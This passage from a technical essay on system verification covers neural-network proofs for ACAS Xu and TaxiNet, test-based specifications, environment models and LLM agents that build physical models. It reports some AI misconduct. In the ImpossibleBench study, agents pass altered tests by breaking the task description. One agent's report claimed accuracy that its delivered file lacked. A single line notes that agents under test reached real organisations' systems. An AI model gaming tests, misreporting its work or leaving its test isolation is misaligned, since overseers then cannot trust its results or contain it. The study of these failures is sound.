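Each additional ReLU can double the number of cases. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, so there can be up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) identifies this growth as the main obstacle for earlier tools. Reluplex postpones splitting into cases. It temporarily allows a ReLU's output to be inconsistent with its input, tries to repair the mismatch, and splits only when repair keeps failing. This let it handle networks about ten times larger than earlier methods could.

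The researchers proved, for instance, that 42 of the networks never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. They also proved that one network always advises a strong right turn when another aircraft is near and approaching from the left. Some intended properties were false, and the solver produced inputs that violated them.

A true statement about a system may contribute little to safety. For example, the property about an approaching aircraft covers two aircraft 1,500 to 1,800 feet apart, flying almost directly at each other at speeds of at least 980 and 960 feet per second. They will meet in less than a second. Even if one of them began a strong turn of 3 degrees per second at once, it would move sideways by only about 20 feet in that time. If they are at the same height, good advice would still come too late.

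The requirement concerns a whole encounter, in which the network gives new advice every second and each turn changes its next inputs. Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran (2022) analysed this closed loop in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe*. They divided the possible situations into small cells and worked backwards from collisions to find the earlier situations that could lead to them. When they could not rule out a collision, they made the cells smaller, and eventually found starting positions from which the original networks also let the aircraft collide. They assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience to the advice and another aircraft that only flew straight, all of which should make collisions easier to avoid.

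The properties proved of these networks were true, and remain true, but the requirement R did not follow from them because the specification S was too weak. This differs from Warsaw, where the deduction was valid but W, the assumptions about the world, was false. The result concerns networks from an early prototype and doesn't show that the ACAS Xu system is unsafe. An official who is given a list of proved properties also needs an argument that the requirement follows from them.

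Tools have improved much since 2017. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the method to convolutional networks, which are commonly used for images. In VNN-COMP, an annual competition, research groups run their tools on shared problems, many of which involve determining whether a network's answer stays the same when one particular input changes slightly. Tools can now often do this for networks far larger than those of ACAS Xu. For the taxiing network, such a proof would cover small changes to one photograph, but the requirement covers every photograph the aircraft will take. To prove anything about all of them, an engineer would also need a model of how the camera turns a view of the taxiway into a picture.

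### When the tests are the specification

People could usually write the specification S for a generated program, because its inputs and outputs are data, but they often write a short prompt instead and leave the details to tests. Berry remarks that the requirements for an AI system are implicitly whatever its test data test. This applies even more directly to a coding agent that works until its tests pass.

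Tests are poor substitutes for requirements and specifications, even when experienced programmers wrote them. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 real software problems described earlier. The auditors examined 138 problems that models often failed to solve, and found that at least 59.4 per cent had tests that reject correct solutions. The share may be lower among the other problems, but these 82 or so make up 16 per cent of the whole set. A test can wrongly reject a solution if, for example, it looks for a function called `apply_payment` when the problem description never mentions that name, because a correct program may call the function something else.

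METR's study found the opposite error. Maintainers would have refused about half of the solutions that passed the tests. The two errors can cancel out in a score. Suppose that 60 of 100 solutions are acceptable, and that the tests reject 15 of those and pass 15 of the others. The score is 60 per cent, which is the true share of acceptable solutions. But a quarter of the solutions that passed are unacceptable, and the accurate score doesn't help a company that installs one of those.

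Agents may also satisfy the tests at the expense of the written task. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changed the tests for programming tasks so that an agent could pass only by violating the description. GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the time on one version of the altered SWE-bench tasks, so it usually followed the tests rather than the description. Newer models may behave differently, and a programmer who finds such a conflict might also trust the test, since descriptions go out of date. The head of billing can limit the problem by withholding some tests from the agent, provided that their expected values come from her staff.

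Another remedy is to link every test to a requirement. *Integrating High-Level Requirements to Low-Level Tests with Machine-Readable V&V Specifications* introduces VNVSPEC, a tool that stores requirements as data, flags vague wording and traces each requirement to its test results. If a requirement that needs testing has no test, the tool marks it "inconclusive" rather than passed. It would therefore have exposed the missing tests for disputed bills only if somebody had entered the rule, because it can't detect unwritten requirements.

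The link records where the more specific requirement came from, but an engineer must also show that meeting it is enough to meet the original. In one of the tool's worked examples, a medical image service must not return a diagnosis when the quality of a picture is outside the operational domain. From this the engineers derive the requirement that the service must reject blurred pictures, and its acceptance criterion is a rejection rate of 100 per cent on a set of blurred pictures. A service that rejected every picture would meet that criterion, and so could one that broke the original requirement by accepting a sharp but badly overexposed picture.

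### Machine-checked proof

Programmers can replace the tests with a formal specification and a proof. In languages such as Dafny and Lean, a programmer writes S as a mathematical statement, and a checker accepts the program only with a proof that it meets S for every permitted input. Coding agents make this more practical because they can write the proof as well as the program, and the checker will reject a bad proof whoever wrote it. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc and colleagues (2025) gave language models thousands of formal specifications and asked for verified programs. The models succeeded on 82 per cent of the problems in Dafny, 44 per cent in Verus (a verifier for Rust) and 27 per cent in Lean. The problems differed between the languages, so the figures can't be used to rank the languages. The models tested are also now a year old.

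There is good evidence that proof removes faults that testing misses. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang and colleagues (2011) used random programs to test compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions. They found faults in every compiler they tested, including CompCert, but they found no wrong translations in the parts of CompCert verified by proof after about six years of processor time.

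Faults that survive a proof tend to lie in what the proof assumes. Fonseca and colleagues (2017) found 16 bugs in three verified distributed systems, in which several computers cooperate over a network. The bugs were in the specifications, the verification tools and the unverified code that connected the systems to the outside world. They found none in the protocols that the developers had proved correct.

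The billing program shows how a proof can succeed with the wrong S. Let bᵢ be the amount owed on bill i before a payment p, and b′ᵢ the amount owed afterwards. For any payment up to the total owed, a programmer might specify that

Σ b′ᵢ = Σ bᵢ − p, with 0 ≤ b′ᵢ ≤ bᵢ for every bill.

The specification S requires that a payment reduce the total owed by the amount paid, that no bill increase, and that no bill drop below zero. When a customer who owes £40 for March and £60 for April pays £30, the agent's program and the staff's method both meet S, so even a perfect proof that the program meets S would not show that it credits the disputed March bill.

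Now the head of billing remembers the rule, and the programmer adds that b′ᵢ = bᵢ for any bill in dispute. If the customer pays £70, the total must fall by £70, but only the April bill may change, and it can fall by at most £60. No program can satisfy both conditions, so an attempt at a proof would fail. The company would have to decide whether to hold the remaining £10 as credit, return it or ask the customer. None of the 140 tests had revealed this problem, because each covered one particular payment and nobody had written a test for this one.

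In principle, a formal S also gives people less to review, since these conditions take a few lines and the code takes 3,000. The saving is smaller for larger systems. The most abstract specification of seL4, a verified operating-system kernel, ran to about 4,900 lines for 8,700 lines of C. The head of billing can't read the formal conditions or the code, so somebody must turn the conditions into examples she can judge, such as the £70 payment. If the agent writes S by describing its own program, the proof will show only that the program matches that description.

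Even a correct S needs W. Godfrey and colleagues warn that computer arithmetic isn't ordinary arithmetic. The earlier fault with payments stored in 16 bits would show up in a proof that models the 16 bits, but not in one that treats pence as unlimited whole numbers. The rule about disputed bills also depends on what happens in the office. A program can provably leave every marked bill alone and still take the customer's £30 for March, because the clerk who took her call wrote the dispute on paper and had not yet marked the bill.

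## Environment models and the assumptions they carry

The proof is still valid despite the clerk's paper note, but it relied on a false description of the office, W. Every guarantee about a system in the world depends on such a description and holds only as far as the description is true.

An environment model is a description of this kind. Anyone who receives one should first find out what sort it is, because engineers use "environment" for things that support very different claims.

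### Samples, simulators and bounding models

A *sample* is a collection of recorded or invented situations, such as the manufacturer's 5,000 test pictures or the payments in the agent's 140 tests. A *simulator* is a program that produces situations on request. The flight simulator X-Plane, for example, draws a runway from any position an engineer chooses, then moves the aircraft as the controller steers. A *bounding model* limits what the surroundings may do but leaves everything within those limits open, so nobody can run it to find out what will happen next. For example, a bounding model might state that the wind pushes the aircraft sideways by at most 10 centimetres in any second.

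Only a bounding model supports a claim about every case. Let E be the set of all sequences of events that the real surroundings can produce, and M the set that the model allows. If

E ⊆ M, and the system is safe for every sequence in M,

then the system is safe for every sequence in E. It doesn't matter that M contains many sequences that will never happen. The price of a generous M is false alarms, because a system may fail on a sequence that only the model allows. If M is too narrow, the guarantee itself is lost.

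Running a simulator for longer can't make it a substitute for M, since a million runs are still a sample. But the same program can be used either for sampling or as a bounding model. If a taxiing simulator picks each gust of wind at random, 10,000 runs cover 10,000 series of gusts. The program serves as a bounding model when a tool instead uses it to work out the effect of every gust up to the limit at every step.

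### Closing an open program

The water company's program does nothing until something calls it, perhaps the payments website or a clerk's screen. A *model checker*, a tool that explores every possible execution of a program, therefore can't start until an engineer supplies the callers. In *Automated Environment Generation for Software Model Checking*, Tkachuk, Dwyer and Păsăreanu describe a tool that generates these callers for Java programs.

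The engineer names the part of the program to be analysed and writes down what its callers may do, for example

    (credit payment | open dispute | close dispute)*

which means any number of these calls in any order. The tool turns this pattern into a small program that makes the calls. Wherever the pattern leaves a choice, the model checker tries every option. The tool also replaces the code that the program itself calls. If a library routine sometimes clears a flag, the replacement either clears it or doesn't, and the model checker again tries both. The generated surroundings can then do everything the pattern and the library code allow, and usually more.

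The team tried this on a NASA training program that simulates the autopilot of an MD-11 airliner. They were looking for mode confusion, in which the pilot misunderstands what the autopilot is doing. The model checker found a sequence of eight pilot actions that led to it. Building the environment by hand had earlier taken about six months and produced a model that was inconsistent with the real code, whereas the tool took less than four minutes. The team promises consistency only "modulo the fidelity of assumption specifications". Their pattern let the pilot raise the target altitude by one to ten clicks at a time, so the search could not find a fault that needs eleven.

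In another trial, the model checker found a deadlock in a library for running simulations in parallel. In a deadlock, parts of a program wait for each other forever. Programmers had built more than ten substantial applications on the library without anyone finding the fault. However, the tool itself relied on unproved assumptions, such as that the callers never hang.

### Deriving the assumption from the program

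An engineer who writes a pattern for the callers may exclude too much or too little. Giannakopoulou, Păsăreanu and Barringer, in *Assumption Generation for Software Component Verification*, derive the condition from the program instead. Given a component T and a property P, they compute an assumption A such that, for every environment E,

E ⊨ A if and only if E ∥ T ⊨ P,

where ⊨ means "satisfies" and ∥ means "running together with". Any surroundings that obey A are safe, and any that break A can lead to a violation of P. A is called the *weakest assumption* because it rules out nothing harmless. The tool may also find that T is safe in all surroundings or in none.

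Their small example also applies to the water company. Suppose a customer owes £100. The billing program reads the balance to deduct a £30 payment, and at the same moment a clerk's screen reads it to add a £20 charge. The program writes £70, and the screen then writes £120. The balance should be £90, but the screen has overwritten the payment. To prevent this, the program and the screen share a lock that only one can hold at a time. The program always takes the lock before an update and releases it afterwards. P is the property that two updates never overlap.

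The tool first combines the program, the lock and P, with no restriction on the screen, and finds all the ways in which updates can overlap. Then it works backwards. If the screen starts an update without the lock, nothing may have gone wrong yet. But the program can now take the lock and start its own update, and the screen has no way to stop it, so the tool counts this state as a failure already. Finally, it deletes the failures and every move that leads to one. These moves remain:

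| The screen's state | What it may do next |
|---|---|
| Has no lock | Take the lock |
| Has the lock, not updating | Start an update, or release the lock |
| Has the lock, updating | Finish the update |

In words, the screen may update a customer's balance only while it holds the lock. The head of billing can ask whoever maintains the screen whether this condition holds, without reading any code. A monitor can also check the condition while the screen is in use. It needs to track only whether the screen holds the lock and whether the screen is updating a balance, and it can raise an alarm at the first update without the lock, often before any payment is lost.

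Giannakopoulou and colleagues used the method on the control software of an experimental Mars rover. A developer suspected that one property could fail but had been unable to produce a failing run. The tool reduced the question to whether another component took a lock before reading a certain variable and kept it until it had cleared the variable. That component's design met the condition. An assumption can also expose a fault in the component it was derived for, as when the only safe callers are ones that hold a lock forever.

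The derivation uses the program and the property but no observations of the callers. It yields the condition W must meet, and someone still has to check whether the real screen meets it.

### TaxiNet with a generated camera

For the taxiing component, the difficult part of the environment to model is the camera view. Nobody can write down the set of all pictures that look like a taxiway, so there is no obvious bounding model in terms of pixels. Two teams have handled this in opposite ways.

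Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, studied a small network that steers a Cessna using greyscale images of 8 by 16 pixels. They trained a second network, a *generator*, to produce such images from the aircraft's distance from the centreline, its heading, and two numbers that stand for whatever else affects the view, such as how much of a painted dash is visible. They then joined the two networks into one with four inputs instead of 128, few enough for a verification tool to search completely.

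The team divided the aircraft's possible positions into 16,384 cells. For each cell, the tool put limits on the steering commands that any generated picture could cause, and the equations of motion then put limits on where the aircraft could go. Suppose that a cell runs from 2.00 to 2.17 metres right of the line, with the aircraft pointing between 4.0 and 4.5 degrees further right. At 5 metres per second, its distance after one second is between

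2.00 + 5 sin 4.0° ≈ 2.35 metres and 2.17 + 5 sin 4.5° ≈ 2.56 metres.

The method treats every cell that overlaps this range as reachable. If no chain of reachable cells leads off the runway, the aircraft provably stays on it. If a chain does, the result is inconclusive, because rounding outwards may have created one of its links.

The aircraft stays on the runway from any starting point on it, as long as the heading error is reasonably small. In a further analysis, with starting angles of up to 10 degrees, it settles near the centre within 16 seconds. These claims cover every picture the generator can draw, which is a different set from the pictures the camera can take. The generator imitates a simulator, because it learned from 10,000 X-Plane pictures of one 200-metre stretch of runway. According to *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024), the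 original pictures were 200-by-360-pixel colour images, and the team replaced its first generator with a smaller network that imitated it, to make verification easier. The team also cut off the ends of the range for the two extra numbers, where the generator drew flawed pictures.

Katz and colleagues knew that the guarantee was only as good as the generator, and they tested the generator by finding the closest picture it could produce to each training picture. This test can detect a generator that has missed part of the runway, and it did detect one that could produce only the gaps between the dashes. But it can't detect that rain or dusk is missing, because no training picture showed them. The team left other weather and times of day to later work.

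### TaxiNet with the camera left out

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, left the camera and the network out of the analysis. They allowed the estimates of distance and heading to be arbitrarily wrong, then computed the weakest assumption about those estimates that would keep the aircraft within 8 metres of the centreline and 35 degrees of its direction. In their simplest version, distance and heading have three bands each, giving nine possible positions and nine possible estimates. The controller responds to each estimate by steering straight, left or right.

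Suppose the aircraft is more than 2.7 metres to the right of the line and pointing at least 12 degrees further right. It has to turn left at once. Three of the nine estimates make the controller turn left, so the derived condition allows all three, even though two are wrong. For example, an estimate that the aircraft is near the line but pointing right gets the position wrong but still makes the controller turn left. Testers can check this condition on any picture with a known position, and it is more closely related to safety than a requirement to be accurate to half a metre. The project's industry partner is using such conditions to help draw up requirements for the network.

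Nobody knows the aircraft's true position in service, so Păsăreanu and colleagues derived another assumption, for use in a monitor, that mentions only the estimates. The monitor can catch wrong estimates this way because the modelled aircraft starts on the line, pointing straight ahead, and each command takes it to exactly one next position. The sequence of commands therefore determines where it is. After a right turn from the line, the next estimate must produce a left turn, and the monitor stops the aircraft if it doesn't. A crosswind or a soft tyre would make this check unreliable, because the real aircraft would no longer be where the commands should have taken it.

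The team also calculated how often the monitor would step in, using the network's measured errors. As *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* records, the network chose the right heading band for only 70 per cent of 11,108 pictures. With the error rates that Păsăreanu and colleagues list, an aircraft on the line and pointing straight ahead has a 29 per cent chance of turning right by mistake. It then has a 26 per cent chance of failing to turn back. Mistaken left turns add very little, so the monitor would stop about 8 per cent of aircraft within two estimates:

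0.29 × 0.26 + 0.05 × 0.03 ≈ 0.08.

The team found that the chance of a stop approaches certainty as the run gets longer, although more slowly for a more accurate network. This is partly because the bands are so coarse that one turn takes the modelled aircraft from the middle band to an outer one. The method can handle much finer bands, and with 101 bands for distance it produced an assumption in under 90 seconds.

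Error rates like these are estimated from a sample and hold only for the conditions in which they were measured. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) gives separate counts for bright and dark pictures. Among pictures where both the true position and the estimate were one of four listed positions, TaxiNet was right on 1,930 of 2,119 bright pictures (91 per cent) and 1,181 of 3,013 dark ones (39 per cent). A stop rate calculated from a mixture of the two would be wrong in both conditions. The calculation also treats errors on successive pictures as independent, which they seldom are.

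The two TaxiNet results differ at almost every point:

| | Katz and colleagues | Păsăreanu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| In place of the camera | A generator | Nothing, since any estimate may occur |
| Systems covered | One steering network, on every picture the generator can draw | Every network whose estimates meet the assumption, in any light or weather |
| The aircraft's motion | Fixed equations, at exactly 5 metres per second | Jumps between bands, with one outcome for each command |
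| Still to be shown | Real pictures are close enough to generated ones | The estimates meet the assumption, or the aircraft can safely stop when they don't |

An official could use both. But neither proof includes wind, and she would have to get that part of W from somewhere else.

### How far to trust a simulator

Much of the evidence about TaxiNet and about driverless cars comes from simulators. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) distinguishes simulators by the assumptions behind them. A simulator built from physical equations may come with explicit conditions, such as the range of speeds for which its tyre model is accurate. A simulator learned from data depends on the data and on how well the learning generalises, which is harder to state as a condition.

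The direct way to check a simulator is to repeat its tests in the real world. Fremont and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, generated scenarios in a simulator and then staged some of them on a test track with a real self-driving car. Roughly six in ten of the scenarios that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe on the track, and more than nine in ten of those that were safe in simulation were also safe on the track. These proportions are rough because there were few track runs, but they suggest that the simulator was useful for choosing what to test. Its results did not establish how the car would behave, since at least one scenario that was safe in simulation was unsafe on the track.

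*Mind the Gap!* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2022) compared a small physical car with its simulated twin. Many test results carried over, but some differences were large enough to threaten conclusions drawn from simulation alone. Results may also differ between simulators. *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (Borg et al., 2021) ran the same tests of a pedestrian-detection system in two commercial simulators and found noticeable differences in the details of the safety violations.

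An official can ask for this kind of comparison at her own airport. Twenty taxi runs, each repeated in the simulator from the same starting position and in the same light, would show whether the simulated aircraft drifts as the real one does. She would learn more from runs near the limits of the operational domain, where the simulator's assumptions are most likely to fail, than from runs in perfect weather.

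W also includes the test's surroundings. In 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI and Anthropic reached the systems of real organisations because the assumption that the tests were isolated was false.

### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending the same approach from narrow settings such as locks and taxiways to AI systems in general, including systems more intelligent than people. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system affects the world, and a *safety specification* describes which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of harm, that anyone can audit and that holds relative to the world model. The world model should include all future effects of the system and its environment that matter to the specification, and should over-approximate them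 if feasible.

The paper's argument starts from the limits of testing. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways round its precautions within a day of its release. There may always be an adversary who is better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs. The paper also cites the history of bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and the rate later fell below 0.4 per cent per decade as engineers came to understand structures better. This supports the case for theory, though better materials and inspection also contributed to the decline.

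Critics doubt that anyone can build the world model. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), objects that proofs are about symbols rather than physical things, and that the systems involved in the gravest risks are too complex to model in enough detail. Over-approximation answers part of this objection, because an engineer can use a limit on the environment's effects instead of predicting them exactly. Suppose an aircraft must stay within 1.5 metres of a line, and the wind pushes it sideways by at most 10 centimetres a second. If it starts on the line and parallel to it, it will stay within 1.5 metres for 15 seconds without correction. The assumed limit on the wind's push could be false, but engineers can test it by measuring the wind.

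The answer is much weaker when a system's effects pass through people. For example, an AI system might write to the water company's customers about their debts. If the world model lets readers react in any way at all, every possible letter could lead to harm, and no system passes. A useful guarantee therefore requires limits on how readers will react, and nobody can measure those limits the way they can measure wind. The specification is no easier, since Dalrymple and colleagues concede that "harm" is hard to define formally. Their proposal is therefore most convincing where a system acts through a few physical channels whose worst-case effects are tolerable.

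The verifier can't check the requirement that the world model include every relevant effect, because it works inside that model, where a missing effect produces no counterexample. A model containing the false assumption about the landing gear at Warsaw would have passed. The proposal allows for a set of world models, or a probability distribution over many, so that the guarantee doesn't have to rest on one. This helps if the right model is in the set, but the verifier still can't detect an effect that every model leaves out.

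Supporters of explicit world models can fairly reply that testing also relies on assumptions about the surroundings, which testers often leave unstated. An explicit model at least gives critics assumptions they can read and challenge. That is a good reason to want one, even for someone who doubts it will ever be complete.

### World models that a system learns

If people can't write the world model, perhaps the AI system can learn it. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) sets out a research programme for this, which draws on earlier results and reports no new experiments. Its example is a robot that delivers packages in a warehouse and must not collide with workers or other robots. The robot would learn a model of the warehouse, and a verifier would check the robot's plans against both the model and an estimate of how wrong the model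 might be.

That estimate, the *abstraction error*, decides how much the verifier's answer is worth. Suppose that at every step the model's probabilities for what happens next are out by at most δ. Then the chance of a collision within n steps is at most

(chance according to the model) + nδ.

If the model gives a 1 in 1,000 chance of failure over 100 steps, and δ is 1 in 10,000 per step, the guarantee is that the real chance of failure is at most 0.1 + (100 × 0.01) = 1.1 per cent. Possible error in the model accounts for 1 percentage point of this, so a better plan could lower the bound by at most 0.1 points.

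A known bound on the error would still be useful, but Delgrange points out that current methods for estimating it assume a fixed body of data or a fully explored environment. His robot has trained mostly in the main corridor. It then finds a shortcut it has seldom used, which the model predicts is fast and safe because no forklift happened to pass during those few visits. The robot is likely to take such routes because a planner searches for the action with the best predicted result. Wang and colleagues warn in their survey that this search tends to favour actions about which the model is too optimistic. An average error measured in the main corridor would greatly understate the error on the shortcut.

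Delgrange would have the verifier mark the shortcut as uncertified until the robot has collected more data. Another safeguard is to keep every model consistent with the data and accept a new plan only if it is an improvement under all of them. Together, these learned models come close to a bounding model. He reports that this method works for small problems with plenty of data. Recent theory extends the idea to large neural networks but doesn't provide a practical algorithm that uses the world model to choose actions.

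For changes that nobody foresaw, such as a blocked corridor, he proposes that a language model write a new world model as a short program and that a model checker test it. The checker can find contradictions in the program, and it can find plans that break the specification. But it compares the program with the specification rather than with the warehouse, so a program that leaves out the forklifts could pass every check. To include them, somebody has to watch the shortcut for long enough or ask the forklift drivers.

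## Causal accounts, and why matching behaviour does not supply one

The forklift drivers can say what would happen if the robot took the shortcut at the busiest hour of the day, which can't be determined from the robot's records. The philosopher James Woodward built a theory of causation on questions like this. In *Making Things Happen* (2003), he holds that X causes Y if some *intervention* on X would change Y. An intervention sets X from outside, in a way that can affect Y only by changing X.

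That condition rules out much ordinary evidence. Suppose the official suspects that the camera network relies on the lights along the taxiway and not on the paint. She could compare pictures from noon, when the lights are off, with pictures from dusk, when they are on. But the whole scene is darker at dusk, so a difference in the estimates might not come from the lights. If she covers the lights at dusk and leaves everything else alone, a change in the estimate has to come from the lights.

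Here, a causal account of a system is a set of answers to what-if questions, and it holds only for the interventions whose effects it gets right. For example, an account might correctly predict what would happen if the sun were higher but be wrong about what would happen if the paint were a different colour.

The official needs such answers whenever something about an accepted system changes, as when the airport repaints the line or the manufacturer switches to a cheaper camera. She also needs them after a failure. Saying that the estimate was three metres out only redescribes the accident. If the explanation is that the network tracked the edge of the hangar's shadow instead of the line, she can check it by removing the hangar from the simulator and running the same evening again. The water company's program is easier to investigate this way, because a programmer can find the line of code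 that sorts bills by date, change it, and see whether the disputed March bill still receives the payment.

### Buying a model from an agent

A client who orders a model of a machine usually wants one that will answer such questions, and tests it by comparing its output with measurements. Frochte and Schmidt (2026), in *LLM Agents as Suppliers of Physical System Models*, investigated what that comparison establishes when an AI coding agent supplies the model. Each agent received a written description of a device and recordings of its behaviour, and had to deliver a working model. The five devices were a mass on a spring, a sled with friction, a motor with a flywheel, a battery-driven drive train and a real switching magnet. The researchers simulated the first four, so they knew the right answers for those, and added random noise to the readings.

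The agents wrote their models in Modelica, a language in which an engineer joins library components such as springs, resistors and gears much as she would join real ones. The joints conserve whatever flows through them, so a model built entirely from physical components normally conserves energy. Frochte and Schmidt graded each delivery in layers:

| Layer | What it checks |
|---|---|
| Conformance | The model runs, and its physics is built from permitted library components |
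| Parameters | Fitted values, such as masses and resistances, agree with independent values |
| Behaviour | The model reproduces the recordings to within √2 times the noise |
| Physical invariant | Power balances where electrical energy becomes mechanical energy |
| Reading | An expert judges whether someone could adapt the model to a changed device |

The other layers counted only if a model passed conformance, but failing one of them did not affect the rest. The researchers also recomputed every result from the delivered file, because an agent's report may not match it. One agent reported values within 0.1 per cent of the true ones but had left its starting guesses in the file, so the delivered model's error against the recordings was 750 times the noise.

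The √2 has a simple derivation. If the sensor noise has standard deviation σ, even a perfect model will miss the readings by about σ. If the model adds an error of its own, of typical size b and unrelated to the noise, the average squared miss is σ² + b². Requiring

σ² + b² ≤ 2σ²

is the same as requiring b ≤ σ, so the model's own error may be as large as the noise but no larger. The exact figure hardly matters here, since moving the threshold anywhere between 1.3 and 1.6 changes the number of passing runs only from 84 to 87.

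Of 138 graded runs on the simulated devices, 85 passed both conformance and behaviour, the study's criterion for solving a task. Two of the sixteen combinations of model and software, Opus 5 in Claude Code and gpt-5.6-sol in Codex, solved all four tasks every time. The total overstates how well agents perform in general, because it leaves out seven language models that never passed the behaviour layer and dropped out early.

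### The motor that created energy

In the drive train, a battery feeds a motor, which turns a load through a gear against a brake. The recordings give the battery current and the output shaft's speed. One delivered model's error against them was only 1.03 times the noise, including on an experiment the agent had been told not to fit. The model then passed five experiments that no agent had seen. But in a twenty-second run, its motor took in 32.9 kilojoules of electrical energy and gave out 62.1 kilojoules of mechanical energy.

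When a motor of this kind turns at speed ω, it generates a voltage kₑω that opposes the battery, and when a current i flows through it, it produces a torque kₜi. With a permanent magnet, kₑ and kₜ are the same physical quantity, and the library's motor component has a single constant for both. The agent had instead assembled the motor from a voltage source, a torque source and two multipliers. It fitted the multipliers independently and got 0.614 for kₑ and 1.158 for kₜ.

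The recordings could not reveal the mistake. The current in the motor follows

L di/dt = U − Ri − kₑω,

where U is the battery's voltage, R the resistance and L the inductance, which slows changes in the current. Multiply U, R, L and kₑ by the same factor. Every term in the equation grows in proportion, so the same current solves it. The torque kₜi hasn't changed either, so the speed stays the same. The recordings therefore fit equally well whatever the factor is. A longer recording, a better sensor or a new braking pattern would supply more values of current and speed, and these are exactly the quantities that the factor leaves alone.

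Invented round numbers show the effect for a factor of one half, with a steady load of 20 newton-metres and no friction:

| | Real motor | Model with two constants |
|---|---|---|
| Battery voltage | 100 V | 50 V |
| Resistance | 1 Ω | 0.5 Ω |
| kₑ | 1 | 0.5 |
| kₜ | 1 | 1 |
| Current | 20 A | 20 A |
| Speed | 80 rad/s | 80 rad/s |
| Electrical power converted | 800 W + 800 W = 1,600 W | 800 W |
| Mechanical power delivered | 1,600 W | 1,600 W |

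Suppose an engineer now replaces the battery with a 120-volt one and enters that voltage from the data sheet. The real motor will turn at (120 − 20)/1 = 100 radians per second. The model, which was right about every experiment with the old battery, predicts (120 − 10)/0.5 = 220 radians per second, more than twice the real speed.

A voltmeter on the battery would have exposed the error, but the client had not agreed to use that kind of measurement. Frochte and Schmidt found the error without a voltmeter. The part of a motor that turns electrical power into mechanical power neither stores nor loses energy, so the power going in, kₑωi, must equal the power coming out, kₜiω. In the delivered model, the output was 1.885 times the input at every instant. The recordings already determine kₜ, so requiring kₑ to equal it fixes the factor. The check works because it uses a law that holds for all such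 motors, which nobody could have inferred from recordings of this motor's current and speed.

It caught one model out of 68. Of the rest, 64 used the library's motor, which cannot break the law, and three built their own but declared one constant for both directions. The study therefore shows that such a fault can pass a normal acceptance, but gives little idea how often it would. An invariant can also hold in a model that is wrong in other ways, just as the water company's program gets the total owed right while crediting the wrong bill.

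### Equal behaviour from different mechanisms

The 27 successful runs on the drive train used 13 different assemblies of components. Most of the variety is harmless. For example, whether a model represents the rotor and the load as one spinning mass or two makes no difference to any output. Frochte and Schmidt compared the assemblies on common parameters and found two mechanisms of energy loss, apart from the faulty motor. Most models had a drag that grows with speed, as in the true system, while a few had a constant friction of about 17.4 newton-metres.

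At the agreed accuracy, the recordings fit both the constant-friction model and the drag model. Once the drive was running, its speed stayed within 15 per cent of its average, so the drag varied by less than 3 newton-metres while the brake applied between 50 and 600. Another experiment of the same kind would resolve this ambiguity, unlike that of the split motor constant. Under a load heavy enough to bring the drive almost to a halt, the constant-friction model's error would exceed the threshold. A careful statistical comparison of the existing data also favours drag, but an acceptance test that checks only whether a model is close enough will pass both.

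The choice between causal accounts that match the same behaviour matters as soon as somebody redesigns a part. Suppose two linked parts always move together and only one of them rubs. A model that puts the friction on the wrong part still gives exactly the right motion. But if an engineer fits a smoother bearing to the part that rubs, the model will fail to predict the improvement.

Two of the models delivered for the real magnet formed a similar pair. The magnet's builder could not tell them apart by their behaviour. The first had iron parts and pole radii close to the measured dimensions. The second contained lengths and areas that corresponded to nothing in the device, and it counted a small air gap twice. The builder would have adapted the first to a new geometry but refitted the second from scratch, though this is one expert's judgement on a handful of models.

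### Changing the device

Frochte and Schmidt also fitted a *black box*, a formula whose coefficients don't represent individual parts, to the mass on a spring. It passed the behaviour layer and all five unseen experiments. They then increased the mass by 50% and, in a separate trial, the stiffness of the spring by 50%. In the agents' models, they changed the corresponding number. Every model that had passed on this device or on the motor with the flywheel stayed within the threshold on the changed versions. The black box's error was 274 to 387 times the noise.

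The comparison was uneven because the black box had no coefficient representing mass, so nobody could adjust it for the heavier mass. When the researchers translated its coefficients into a mass, a spring and a damper, it passed both trials comfortably. It had lacked a correspondence between its numbers and the parts of the device. A textbook supplies that correspondence for a mass on a spring, but nobody has it for the weights of the camera network.

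Building from components didn't always help. On the sled, the recordings covered too few levels of force to determine how the friction worked. Of the 19 models that had passed, only 6 stayed within the threshold on every changed sled, although 11 of the other 13 exceeded it only slightly, on a single experiment. In Zeigler and Sarjoughian's terms, such models could predict without being structurally valid.

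### Telling the supplier what counts as close enough

Most of the failed runs had a simpler fault than any of these. In 40 of the 53, the model's error already exceeded the threshold on the data the agent had fitted it to. The task gave the noise level, so the agent could have noticed the excess by dividing the error by the noise level. It still delivered the model, even though in 23 of the 40 runs its report mentioned excess error or a limitation of the model. However, the task never stated a threshold.

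In a follow-up, Frochte and Schmidt took three combinations of agent and task that had usually failed in this way and added the acceptance criterion to the instructions. Without the criterion, 0 of 9 runs succeeded, and with it 13 of 24 did. Many agents had joined the sampled input values with straight lines, which turns a sudden push into a gradual one. Every successful run had found a better method. The criterion made the agents look at the gap, but they still had to discover its cause. Because Frochte and Schmidt chose combinations that had usually failed, the result doesn't show how much a stated criterion would help elsewhere. The criterion also wouldn't have ruled out the energy-creating model, which met it easily.

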